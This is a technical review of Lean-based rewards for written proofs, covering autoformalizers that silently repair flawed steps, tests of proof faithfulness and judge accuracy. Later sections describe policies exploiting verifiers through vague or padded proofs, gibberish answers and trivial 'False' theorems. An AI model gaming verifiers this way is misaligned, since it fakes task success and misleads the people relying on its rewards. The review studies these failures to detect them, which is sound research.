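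Gui and colleagues recommend training translators on flawed inputs, as do Cornish and colleagues, but neither group has tried it. Cornish and colleagues have released more than 100,000 translated steps, with Lean verdicts, that could be used for this. Good examples of flawed whole proofs are hard to make. According to *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), a model meant to plant a specific mistake in a Lean proof often changed something unrelated or altered the theorem, and many of the modified proofs still compiled. A program that makes the same substitution in the prose and in its Lean translation might work better for mistakes in numbers and symbols.

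### Is repair harmless when the gap is routine?

Every written proof leaves out some steps, so an autoformalizer that added nothing would reject nearly all of them. It has to fill routine gaps, but people disagree about which gaps are routine.

Gui and colleagues tried to delete only explicit reasoning, such as the use of a theorem or a calculation, and not connecting words like "thus". Some of their deletions are still mild. One example derives x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1 from (x − 3)² ≥ 0, and deleting the justification leaves only the bare inequality. A translator that proves it with one short tactic counts as reverting the deletion, yet many readers would accept the inequality without justification. The deletion results therefore probably overstate how often models hide a gap that a grader would mark down.

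The number and symbol edits are harder to excuse, though some of them resemble typing errors. If a proof has 16 in one line and every other line is consistent with 14, a human reader would probably correct it. The false factorization of the cubic is different because the conclusion depends on it. If the autoformalizer repairs both, the reward does not reflect this difference.

The acceptable size of a gap also depends on the audience. LeanSide warns students about large jumps even in steps it has verified, because a proof can be valid in Lean and still skip a step that the course instructor requires. A reward could similarly allow only gaps that a simple tactic can close. But `linarith` closes the whole of 2x + 3 = 17 in one step, and one of the models in Gui and colleagues' study proved an entire competition problem with `norm_num`. On problems that easy, this rule would accept an empty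 proof.

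## How can one test that a Lean proof matches the written proof?

A test for silent repair has to compare the written proof with the Lean proof. A Lean statement is faithful to a written theorem if it makes the same claim about the same objects under the same hypotheses. A faithful Lean proof must also follow the written argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a Lean proof faithful when each step corresponds to a particular sentence of the written proof, in the same order and under the assumptions that the sentence uses. If the sentence is wrong, its faithful translation is a wrong Lean claim, which Lean should reject.

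### Why proofs are harder to compare than statements

One can compare two Lean statements by trying to prove that each implies the other. There is no such logical test for proofs, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. For example, Lean treats the two-step proof that 2x + 3 = 17 gives x = 7 as equal to the one-word `linarith` proof.

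Lean proofs and written proofs also have different building blocks. While checking a proof, Lean keeps a proof state, made up of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove, and each tactic changes that state. A written proof is made up of sentences, which can state a fact, introduce a goal, cite a theorem, or do several of these at once.

*ProofFlow* illustrates the mismatch with the theorem that if x⁵ + 7x³ + 5x ≥ x⁴ + x² + 8, then x ≥ 0. The written proof supposes that x is negative and finds the sign of each term, then concludes that the left side is negative, that the right side is positive, and that this contradicts the inequality. A typical Lean proof lists the signs of the terms and uses one `linarith` for the remaining three steps, so nothing in the Lean text corresponds to the written claim that the left side is negative.

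A Lean proof also has to include details that writers leave out. Mao and colleagues conclude that complete faithfulness is unattainable, since a Lean proof that reproduced every gap wouldn't compile. At best, a test can check conditions that a faithful proof must meet, but a proof that meets them may still be unfaithful.

### Is it the right theorem?

A Lean proof is not useful as a reward signal if the theorem was mistranslated. If the mistranslated theorem is false, the pipeline rejects every correct solution. If it is trivially true, like the claim in the candy problem that 12 is a multiple of 6, the pipeline can accept any solution, even an empty one. The pipeline therefore has to check that the theorem was translated correctly before comparing the proofs.

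*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to test whether a generated statement is equivalent to a reference statement. The system translates a written theorem and its proof into Lean together. It retrieves five Lean proofs that resemble the written one, gives them to a fine-tuned prover as examples, and allows up to five rounds of repair. The evaluation used the 244 miniF2F problems, which already have Lean statements. For each output that compiled, Gemini 2.5 Pro had up to five tries at proving in Lean that the generated statement is true if and only if the reference statement is. Lean checks that proof, so a statement can't pass on Gemini's judgment alone.

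Equivalence is a weaker condition than it sounds, because any two proven theorems are equivalent:

```lean
theorem same (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : A ↔ B :=
  ⟨fun _ => hB, fun _ => hA⟩
```

Here `hA` and `hB` are proofs of A and B, and each direction of the equivalence ignores its premise and returns the existing proof of its conclusion. If any proof method were allowed, the faulty candy theorem would count as equivalent to the correct one. Jana and colleagues therefore allow only certain tactics, such as `rfl`, `simp` and `ring`, which mostly simplify expressions.

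The restriction helps but leaves errors in both directions. `simp` reduces both 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 × 5 = 15 to "true", so it can still prove two easy, unrelated statements equivalent. It may also fail to prove two statements equivalent when the reason is less obvious, as happened with the two ways of saying that a problem has infinitely many solutions.

Compiling is weak evidence that a Lean output has the right meaning. With one attempt per problem, 32.8% of ProofBridge's outputs compiled and 16.4% also passed the equivalence test, so half of the compiling outputs failed it. With 32 attempts, the figures were 95.5% and 62.7%. When Jana and colleagues gave the underlying prover five randomly chosen examples, the share of problems with a compiling output rose from 75.0% to 93.9%, but the share with an equivalent statement fell from 40.2% to 31.6%.

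*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related test, Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence, and reports that it improved accuracy from 82.5% to 90.5% and precision from 70.6% to 100%. Such tests need a reference Lean statement, which a training pipeline could prepare once per problem.

ProofBridge's test accepts any Lean proof of the right theorem, whether or not it follows the written proof, so a system can score well on it and still undo most edits to the written argument, as Gui and colleagues found. The training data may contribute to this, since it consists of 38,951 pairs in which Gemini wrote the prose from a finished Lean proof. It therefore included no examples of a flawed written proof paired with a faithful translation that Lean rejects.

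### Recording which step depends on which

*ProofFlow* tests the structure of the argument. A language model reads the written theorem and proof and builds a graph whose nodes are the theorem's conditions, any definitions, the intermediate claims and the conclusion. An arrow from one node to another means that the proof of the second uses the first. A program checks that the graph has no cycles or forward references and that every node except a conclusion has an outgoing arrow. Another model call turns each node into a Lean lemma, and a third fills in the tactics.

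Each lemma has only its recorded dependencies as hypotheses. For the lucky solution to 2x + 3 = 17, the lemmas would be:

```lean
lemma step1 (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : 2 * x = 16 := by sorry
lemma step2 (x : ℝ) (h₁ : 2 * x = 16) : x = 7 := by sorry
```

Both are false, so no prover can fill them in. An ordinary `have` would leave the original equation available as a shortcut in the second step. *ProofFlow* includes a real example of this in a proof that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. The written proof expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1 and then factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1. Without the graph, the prover derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1, so the Lean proof did not use the expansion.

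When the tactics fail to prove a lemma, the pipeline tries to prove the lemma's negation. If that succeeds, the pipeline reports an error in the written proof. Otherwise, it reports a failure of the prover.

The quality of the whole translation is a single number called ProofScore. For a proof with n steps,

$$\text{ProofScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \, c_i \, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the Lean lemma matches the written step, $c_i$ is 1 if the finished lemma compiles and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is 1 if its dependencies match those in an accepted graph of the proof. A proof can have several accepted graphs. For example, 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 can count as one step or two. Suppose a four-step proof has one step with wrong dependencies, one that doesn't compile, one perfect step and one with $f_i$ = 0.8. Its score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45.

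On 184 undergraduate-level problems, the pipeline scored 0.545, compared with 0.279 for translating the whole proof at once and 0.046 for a method that treats steps independently. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, because every $d_i$ automatically counts as 1 when the pipeline enforces its graph, while the other methods can lose points on $d_i$.

ProofScore is also unsuitable as a reward for written proofs. A faithful translation of a false step can't compile, so it scores 0. A translator that corrects the step gets $c_i$ = 1 and loses only what the matching score $f_i$ deducts. If the judge gives the corrected step 0.8, the corrected translation scores 0.8 and the faithful one scores 0.

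Mao and colleagues object that *ProofFlow* checks whether the graph is well formed but not whether each step's tactics use the premises that step declares. A language model also writes the self-contained version of each step, which is then turned into a Lean lemma. If the model changes 16 to 14, every later stage can be faithful to the altered step, and the Lean proof still won't match the written one.

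### Euclid, one sentence at a time

Pistis, a system by Mao and colleagues, covers 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. It starts from an existing Lean statement, so it deals only with the proof.

The main example is Proposition 6 of Book I, which says that if two angles of a triangle are equal, so are the sides opposite them. Given a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C, Euclid supposes that AB is longer than AC and marks a point D on AB so that DB equals AC. Triangles DBC and ACB are then congruent, which is impossible because DBC is only part of ACB. A short Lean proof instead shows that the triangle is congruent to its own mirror image, so the two sides are equal. This proof is valid, but it uses neither the point D nor the contradiction.

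Pistis first splits the written proof into pieces, identifies the claim and the assumptions in each, and translates them into Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs. The result has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, joined in order, reproduce the written proof exactly | Program |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes a single claim | Human expert |
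| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each claim and assumption means what the words mean | Human expert |
| Order | The claims appear in the Lean proof in the written order | Program |
| Citation | Any proposition that a sentence cites appears in the Lean proof before that sentence's claim | Program |

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then proves the claims in order. It can add intermediate facts, but other programs prevent it from changing the translated claims or skipping ahead. If the agent can't prove a claim, it can try to prove the negation or find a geometric configuration that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses but violates the claim. In one test, an AI-written proof included the claim that a certain angle was a right angle, and Lean confirmed a proof that it wasn't.

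The method revealed gaps and errors in Euclid's text. Automated tactics couldn't establish 33 of the 311 assumptions that Euclid's sentences rely on, and Mao and colleagues marked these as gaps. They also found 17 other gaps and two wrong citations. The proof of Proposition 1 of Book III bisects a line segment but cites Proposition 9 of Book I, which bisects an angle, instead of Proposition 10. In Proposition 35 of Book III, about two chords that cross inside a circle, Euclid covers the cases where both or neither pass through the center but omits the case where only one does.

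The conditions still allow some bad reasoning. Suppose a solution to 2x + 3 = 17 says, "2x = 14, and since 7 is prime, x = 7." The assumption that 7 is prime is true, and x = 7 is provable from the earlier lines, so a check of this kind would accept the sentence even though whether 7 is prime is irrelevant.

In its current form, Pistis is also far too expensive for reinforcement learning. The proof-filling stage alone cost $15.60 per successful proof. At that price, checking the 1,024 solutions in one JURY-RL update would cost about $16,000, and a human expert would also have to approve the translations.

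### Checking the steps that look suspicious

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to find the first wrong step in a written proof, or to report that there is none. It drops the requirement that one Lean proof follow the whole text. Its instructions forbid repairing anything, whereas the earlier work led by Wang rewrote proofs before translation.

1. A language model splits each step into single inferences and arranges them as a tree of proof states, written in prose. Each state lists the available assumptions and the current goal.
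2. The model rates how suspicious each transition between states looks. It selects the earliest suspicious one, along with up to six transitions before it.
3. For each selected transition, the system writes out what has to be true for it to be valid. For a case split, for example, the cases must cover every possibility. A newly introduced fact has to pass its own check before another claim can use it as a premise.
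4. A small program evaluates claims that contain only numbers. For the rest, the model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it compiles and a semantic checker, also a language model, approves it.
5. A prover then has ten minutes to prove the statement or, if the transition looked wrong, its negation. Running out of time counts as inconclusive.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model decides from all the local results.

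The semantic checker works with a faithfulness score:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

To compute $S_{\text{prem}}$, the checker lists the premises of the written claim and scores from 0 to 1 how well the Lean statement preserves each one, then takes the average. $S_{\text{conc}}$ does the same for the conclusion. $S_{\text{hol}}$ is the average of five further scores:

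- whether the Lean statement checks the same inference
- whether it concerns the same objects
- whether implications and quantifiers run in the same direction
- whether premises are still premises and conclusions still conclusions
- whether it is a real mathematical claim and not an empty one.

A Lean version of the written step "since x > 0 and x² = 9, x = 3" might omit x > 0. It then keeps one of the two premises, so $S_{\text{prem}}$ is 0.5, while $S_{\text{conc}}$ is 1. If the five other scores average 0.9, the total is √0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64. The omission makes the Lean statement false, because x could be −3. Without the check, Lean would appear to refute a correct step. Some errors, such as proving the converse or assuming the conclusion, disqualify a Lean proof whatever its total score.

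One proof included the claim that X² + 7 is the sum of the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. The Lean statement kept all four polynomials, and the prover showed that the identity fails. At X = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 12.

Another case unintentionally shows why a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the prose beside it is correct. A written proof derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that this is wrong. Wang and colleagues write that the correct value is 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. The Lean theorem states only that a isn't 4/3, which is true for either value.

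On 350 olympiad-style proofs, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 identified the first error, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the same model reading the proof directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. GPT-4o wrote the proofs without being told to make mistakes, so the errors are more realistic than Gui and colleagues' edits. Mathematics PhD students labeled the proofs. The olympiad set contains only algebra and number theory, which suit this method better than geometry or combinatorics.

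### Language-model judges and back-translation

Each of these systems uses a language model or a person to compare meanings at some point. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a model checks each Lean statement against its source and sends it back for redrafting until the model approves it. JURY-RL's consistency checker has a similar role.

In Mao and colleagues' study, a model judge preferred the same system as human judges, but by a wider margin. The human judges were 14 formal-methods researchers and students, who compared Pistis with LeanEuclid, an earlier Lean version of Book I, without knowing which was which. They rated Pistis 4.52 out of 5 and LeanEuclid 3.68 for how closely the Lean proofs followed Euclid, and preferred Pistis 2.89 times as often. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred it 5.2 times as often. All the proofs in this comparison were valid,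 so it doesn't show whether the people or the model could spot a repaired error.

*FaithSieve* provides the more useful test. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements without seeing the semantic checker's verdicts.

| Experts' verdict | Checker accepted | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (115) | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful (20) | 13 | 7 |

The checker's precision is 89%, but 85% of the statements were faithful. It agreed with the experts on 112 of 135 statements, while a checker that approved everything would have agreed on 115. It accepted 65% of the 20 unfaithful statements, which had added assumptions, weakened the claim, or made it trivial. Because that sample is so small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

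Redrafting until the judge approves makes this weakness worse. If the judge has an independent 65% chance of accepting each unfaithful draft, a translator that writes only unfaithful drafts has a 96% chance of getting one approved within three tries.

In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the source turns the Lean text back into prose, and a person or another model compares that prose with the original. The students who used LeanSide saw their proofs in this form. For the lucky solution, back-translating a repaired Lean proof would give "2x = 14, so x = 7", and a reader could easily see that the student had written 16.

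If the repair is a one-word `linarith` proof, though, the back-translation can include only the claim that the result follows from the equation, so the reader has to notice a missing line instead of a wrong one. Back-translation can also hide some mistranslations. A Lean statement that accidentally uses whole-number division in 64^(1/3) would probably be translated back as "the cube root of 64", which matches the source.

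Mao and colleagues list back-translation among the standard checks for statements. They don't use it to test proofs, and neither do Jana and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, so these studies don't show how often it would agree with a human expert.

### Is judging a match easier than judging a proof?

Even if a learned judge decides whether the Lean text matches the prose, the pipeline is arguably more trustworthy than a model that reads the proof and grades it, because matching is easier than grading. To compare "2x = 16" with `2 * x = 14`, a judge doesn't need to know which equation is true, follow the rest of the argument or resist a confident tone. A false step also gets through only if the translator turns it into a provable one and the judge misses the change.

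FaithSieve's results partly support this reply. It outperformed direct reading with the same model, and although it used 137 times as many tokens, the extra computation doesn't fully explain the advantage. On 200 problems from another benchmark, with the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, FaithSieve was right 61.0% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a majority vote over 241 direct readings, which used about as much computation.

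On the two main test sets, however, FaithSieve gained by rejecting fewer correct proofs and by locating errors more precisely, not by catching more flawed proofs:

| GPT-5.4 | Correct proofs wrongly flagged | Flawed proofs wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, direct reading | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| University, direct reading | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
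| University, FaithSieve | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

As a reward source, FaithSieve would thus reject fewer sound proofs than a direct reader would, but accept about as many flawed ones.

The semantic checker's record counts against the reply. GPT-5.4 passed only 4% of the flawed olympiad proofs when it read them directly, while the checker accepted 65% of the unfaithful statements. The errors weren't equally hard to catch, because the unfaithful statements had already compiled and were often close to the originals, while some of the flawed proofs probably contained obvious mistakes. Still, these results don't suggest that matching is easier.

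The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on the translator. LeanSide mistranslated 19% of incorrect steps. If all of these became provable and a judge missed 65% of them, about 12% of incorrect steps would pass. If a translator repaired almost every incorrect step, the judge would be nearly the only safeguard, and about 65% of incorrect steps would pass. The checker also rejected 10 of 115 faithful statements. If a reward required its approval on every step, about half of all correct eight-step proofs would fail, assuming its errors are independent.

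Even a weak filter seems better than none. When Wang and colleagues loosened the filter, FaithSieve's accuracy at finding the first error in the olympiad proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below that of direct reading. This is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which the checker was no better than approving everything, but the audit's small sample may not represent the statements that matter most in a full run.

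Matching is probably easier when the question is narrow. Gui and colleagues' judge was reliable when it had to find one value in the Lean text, but it missed changed numbers when it had to decide whether two proofs carried out the same steps. A pipeline can therefore ask a judge for specific items, such as the number in each line, the direction of each inequality and the theorem each sentence cites, and use a program to compare the answers. This comparison won't catch irrelevant reasons or subtly weakened claims, which still need broader judgments.

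## Can the trained model learn to exploit the autoformalizer?

The studies of silent repair tested fixed sets of solutions, but during reinforcement learning the solutions change because the policy writes more of whatever earned a reward. If some kind of writing tends to produce a bad translation that Lean accepts, training will make that kind of writing more common.

A Lean reward for written reasoning depends on an autoformalizer, a check that the Lean text matches the prose, and the kernel. The kernel stays the same throughout training, and a solution's wording can't influence it. The autoformalizer is a language model, and the matching check usually is too. Their accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor predictor of their accuracy on the unusual text that a long training run can produce.

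A simplified calculation shows how quickly an exploit could spread. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses a style that the pipeline accepts 95% of the time, whether or not the mathematics is correct. The pipeline accepts 88% of correct ordinary solutions, as the JURY-RL pipeline does, and no incorrect ones. As in the earlier example of terse and explicit styles, each round's mix of styles matches the mix among the solutions accepted in the previous round. If a share b of ordinary solutions is correct, the ratio of exploiting to ordinary solutions is multiplied by 0.95/(0.88b) each round.

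| Share of ordinary solutions that are correct | Growth per round | Rounds until the exploit is in half of all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 38 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 3 |

Exploits should therefore spread fastest on problems that the policy can't solve, where honest attempts get almost no reward. False rejects also make exploits spread faster, because they lower the reward for honest attempts. Testing the pipeline beforehand might not reveal the exploit, since a random sample of 500 solutions has a 61% chance of containing no example of one this rare.

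### What an exploit could look like

The simplest way the model could exploit the autoformalizer is by writing vague proofs. A proof that names a general method and then states the conclusion contains no false line for Lean to reject. If the autoformalizer or prover supplies the missing argument, the solution passes, and a judge comparing the solution with its formalization finds no contradiction. LeanSide gave an early hint of this when it sometimes turned vague remarks in students' proofs into stronger claims than the students had made. If this happened in training, solutions would become less specific as the reward rose.

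The model could also prove a narrower claim than the one it was given. If the problem asks for a proof for every whole number, the model might prove the claim only for even numbers, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. This can't work if the pipeline prepares its Lean statement in advance.

Final answers have a similar loophole. Lin and colleagues give the example of finding all real x with x² = 4, where the answer "the set of all x with x² = 4" is provably correct but solves nothing. They report that when a prover fills in the answer itself during reinforcement learning, this shortcut causes reward hacking, meaning that the prover raises its reward without doing the task better. They block the shortcut by letting their prover propose a new answer only when all the existing candidates are integers or finite decimals, and by requiring the new answer to be one too.

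### Has anyone observed this?

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against an autoformalizer that translates its written reasoning and also used a more reliable measure to track whether that reasoning was correct. The evidence that such a policy would learn to exploit the autoformalizer is therefore indirect.

JURY-RL comes closest, but its autoformalizer receives only the problem and the final answer. Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding only verified answers leaves less room for the formatting tricks that fool language-model judges. The vote also adds some protection, because a lone answer would rarely win it. If one solution in 100 contains an exploiting answer, at least one of the eight solutions in a group contains one 7.7% of the time, but two or more do only 0.27% of the time. A pipeline that graded every solution separately would reward the exploit even when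 only one solution in the group contained it.

Their training run on Qwen2.5-7B shows no sign of large-scale exploitation. The share of winning answers that Lean approved rose by 17.7 percentage points, and the share that were correct rose by 17.0.

### Learned answer checkers

Policies do exploit learned verifiers in a simpler setting, where the verifier only compares a final answer with a known one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the language model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

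After about 450 training iterations, the reward from this verifier jumped. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded solutions to 1,000 of the training problems as a stand-in for the true reward, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders on a separate sample. The reward based on GPT-4o's grades didn't jump, and it fell steeply toward the end of training. In most of the exploits, the answer was a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish.

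The same model without fine-tuning was less accurate on the test set, but its reward stayed close to the oracle's during training. The best policy trained with it averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.6 with the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0 with the rule-based program alone. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore did not predict which verifier would work better as a reward in training.

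Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of misleading answer. The model without fine-tuning accepted more than 20% of the wrong answers in several categories, even though no policy had exploited it. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Larger verifiers tended to accept fewer misleading answers, but two 72-billion-parameter models differed widely. The general-purpose one accepted 1.2% on average, while the mathematics-specialized one accepted 12.0%.

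Verifiers that output only a verdict, without written reasoning, resisted exploitation much better. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against one of these, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. A Lean pipeline could use such a verifier for its matching check, but the autoformalizer can't use this defense because it has to write long text. The kernel provides a different defense, since gibberish can't make a false theorem provable.

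### Training against an exact oracle

GPT-4o is itself a fallible judge. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task about access control, not mathematics, whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model must explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. An explanation scores well if it cites the responsible features and few others.

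They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against deliberately degraded versions of it. Before this training, the model's true reward on 96 held-out cases was 0.731. The table shows some of the results, with two values where they ran two random seeds.

| Verifier used for training | Reward it reported at the end of training | True reward on held-out cases |
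|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no responsible feature is missing | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The verifier in the second row, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the sufficiency proxy, is the most similar to Lean. Lean checks that the premises are enough to prove the conclusion and doesn't penalize extra ones. The policy responded by padding its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. A proof writer could similarly list true but irrelevant facts and leave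 the prover to find the useful ones.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Every explanation named the right decision, so rewards were identical within nearly every group, and 137 of the 150 updates carried no learning signal. An autoformalizer that repairs every proof of a true theorem would also push a pipeline toward identical rewards.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although it also reported a reward of 1.00. A high reward is therefore no proof of exploitation.

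Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes from a measurement that needs no training. They call it selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. In an initial audit it was 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy and 0.504, a coin flip, for the check of the decision alone. We can calculate it for a Lean pipeline as well. If Lean accepts a share $A_s$ of sound proofs and a share $A_f$ of flawed ones, then

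$$\text{selection error} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - A_s + A_f)$$

In Gui and colleagues' study, the compile rates for miniF2F proofs with a changed number give a selection error of 0.51 for Gemini, 0.49 for ProofBridge and 0.45 for ProofFlow. All three are close to chance on small numerical errors. Unlike the check of the decision alone, they also reject many proofs, so a policy would still receive updates, but most would be noisy.

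For the same amount of selection error reaching the policy, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different training software, including runs on a second model. Training on the sufficiency proxy lowered the true reward in all 10 repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them, but the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. They couldn't explain the difference, and the models were also small.

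They recommend a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient. For Lean, that favors a system like LeanSide, which rejected many correct proofs but passed few flawed ones. Strictness doesn't remove the risk, though, because rejecting correct proofs helps an exploit spread.

### Autoformalizers trained by reinforcement learning

A policy exploiting an autoformalizer would produce text whose translation Lean accepts too easily. When researchers train the autoformalizer itself, its output goes straight to Lean, and the same weakness appears immediately. *FormaRL* rewards a translated statement only if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the problem. The paper also reports the effect of leaving out either condition, tested on undergraduate problems.

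| Reward | Statements that compiled | Statements judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

When compiling was the only condition, the model learned to write the same trivial statement for every problem. In one example, the theorem's name refers to the problem, but the theorem states only "False", with `sorry` for a proof. When consistency was the only condition, the model copied the problem's natural-language wording into its answer. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* likewise reports that rewarding compilation alone gives valid but empty statements. It adds a reward for similarity of meaning and a penalty for drifting from the original model, and finds the penalty important. Its best model's statements compiled on the first attempt 26.0% of the time, up from 17.3%, but their equivalence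 to reference statements improved only modestly.

Combining the two checks prevented the collapse in *FormaRL*, but the consistency judge can still make mistakes. The smaller of the two judges rejected 92.2% of deliberately wrong translations of miniF2F problems and 79.7% on the undergraduate set. If its errors are independent and a translator makes eight wrong attempts at a problem, the judge would accept at least one of them about 48% of the time on miniF2F and 84% on the undergraduate set. A policy that learns the judge's weaknesses would get wrong translations accepted more often than that.

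*FormaRL* checks for reward hacking with a manual review of 100 statements from each of two translators. For the translator trained with *FormaRL*, the judge approved 50.4% of statements and the human reviewers approved 38.8%. For an existing translator, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's approval rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, so the paper concludes that there is no evidence of hacking. That conclusion is fair, but with only 100 samples per translator, the review could miss a change of several points.

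In software verification, models can exploit weak specifications even when the checker is sound. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trains models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose compiler can prove that a program meets its specification. In the first run, the share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications. After vulnerable and underspecified tasks were removed, training that let the model revise its attempts raised the verified share from 9.7% to 31.1%. Provers that write Lean directly can also find loopholes. In LongCat-Flash-Prover's case, 97.9% of sampled proofs passed the syntax check before its developers fixed a loophole, and 69.8% passed afterward.

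### Should the autoformalizer stay frozen?

JURY-RL keeps its autoformalizer frozen while the policy trains. Developers can therefore measure the autoformalizer's error rates before training, and any change in the acceptance rate must come from the policy. But the autoformalizer's weaknesses also remain, so a policy that finds one can exploit it for the rest of the run.

Training the autoformalizer alongside the policy could remove weaknesses as they appear, but the result depends on how the autoformalizer is rewarded. If it is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its translation, the policy can write vaguer proofs while the autoformalizer gets better at completing them, and both models' rewards rise. Rewarding the autoformalizer for faithfulness instead encourages it to preserve the policy's mistakes in its translations. However, this requires a judge of faithfulness, and the two models may together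 find text that misleads the judge.

Opposing rewards only partly address this problem. *GAR* (2025) trains a Lean prover together with a model that combines existing problems into harder ones. The problem writer's reward rises as the prover's success rate falls, but is zero if the prover never succeeds. The prover can still cheat by altering the statement it has to prove, so GAR also needed a penalty that shrinks the reward in proportion to how often this happens. GAR works with formal statements, so it doesn't test whether an autoformalizer can stay faithful to prose.

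*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* removes the separate autoformalizer and has the policy write formal versions of its own reasoning steps, which a prover checks. The policy therefore controls both the argument and its translation. A sound prover can verify the formal steps, but not whether they match any accompanying prose. The experiments cover first-order logic, where translation is much simpler than in most mathematics.

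A compromise would be to freeze the autoformalizer during each stage of policy training, then have people examine suspicious solutions and retrain the autoformalizer on the failures they find. None of these projects has tried this with written proofs.

### Checking the solutions with a second pipeline

Developers can look for exploitation by grading some solutions with a system not used for the reward, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. For a Lean reward, this could be a second pipeline with a different autoformalizer, prover and matching judge. At each checkpoint, the second pipeline would grade a sample of the solutions that the reward pipeline had accepted. The confirmation rate is the share of that sample that the second pipeline also accepts.

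Suppose the first pipeline accepts 40% of solutions early in training and the second confirms 80% of those, so both accept 32% of all solutions. Later, the first accepts 70% and the second confirms half of those, so both accept 35%. The reward has risen by 30 percentage points but the share accepted by both has risen by only 3, which suggests that most of the gain comes from something specific to the first pipeline. The warning sign is a fall in the confirmation rate, so the two pipelines don't have to agree perfectly at the start. A sample of 300 accepted solutions per checkpoint is enough to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 70%. Each check should use the same problems, since a change in difficulty can also lower the rate.

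The second pipeline needs to be substantially different from the first. *FormaRL* compared translators trained with two consistency judges, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On the first attempt, the translator trained with Qwen scored higher, 11.7% to 9.6%. But Qwen also judged the final test, so some of that lead may come from the translator having learned what Qwen approves. With 16 attempts, the translator trained with DeepSeek scored higher, 33.6% to 31.3%.

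Even unrelated autoformalizers can have the same weakness. Most of those in Gui and colleagues' study corrected numbers that had been changed, so a second pipeline built from one of them could confirm a vague or flawed proof that the first had accepted. A stricter system that translates each step separately, with only the hypotheses that the step uses, would be better. Developers can also plant errors by having a program change one number in each accepted solution, then grade the results with both pipelines. If the planted errors lower the first pipeline's acceptance rate by less and less as training goes on, the policy is moving toward writing in which errors don't reach Lean.

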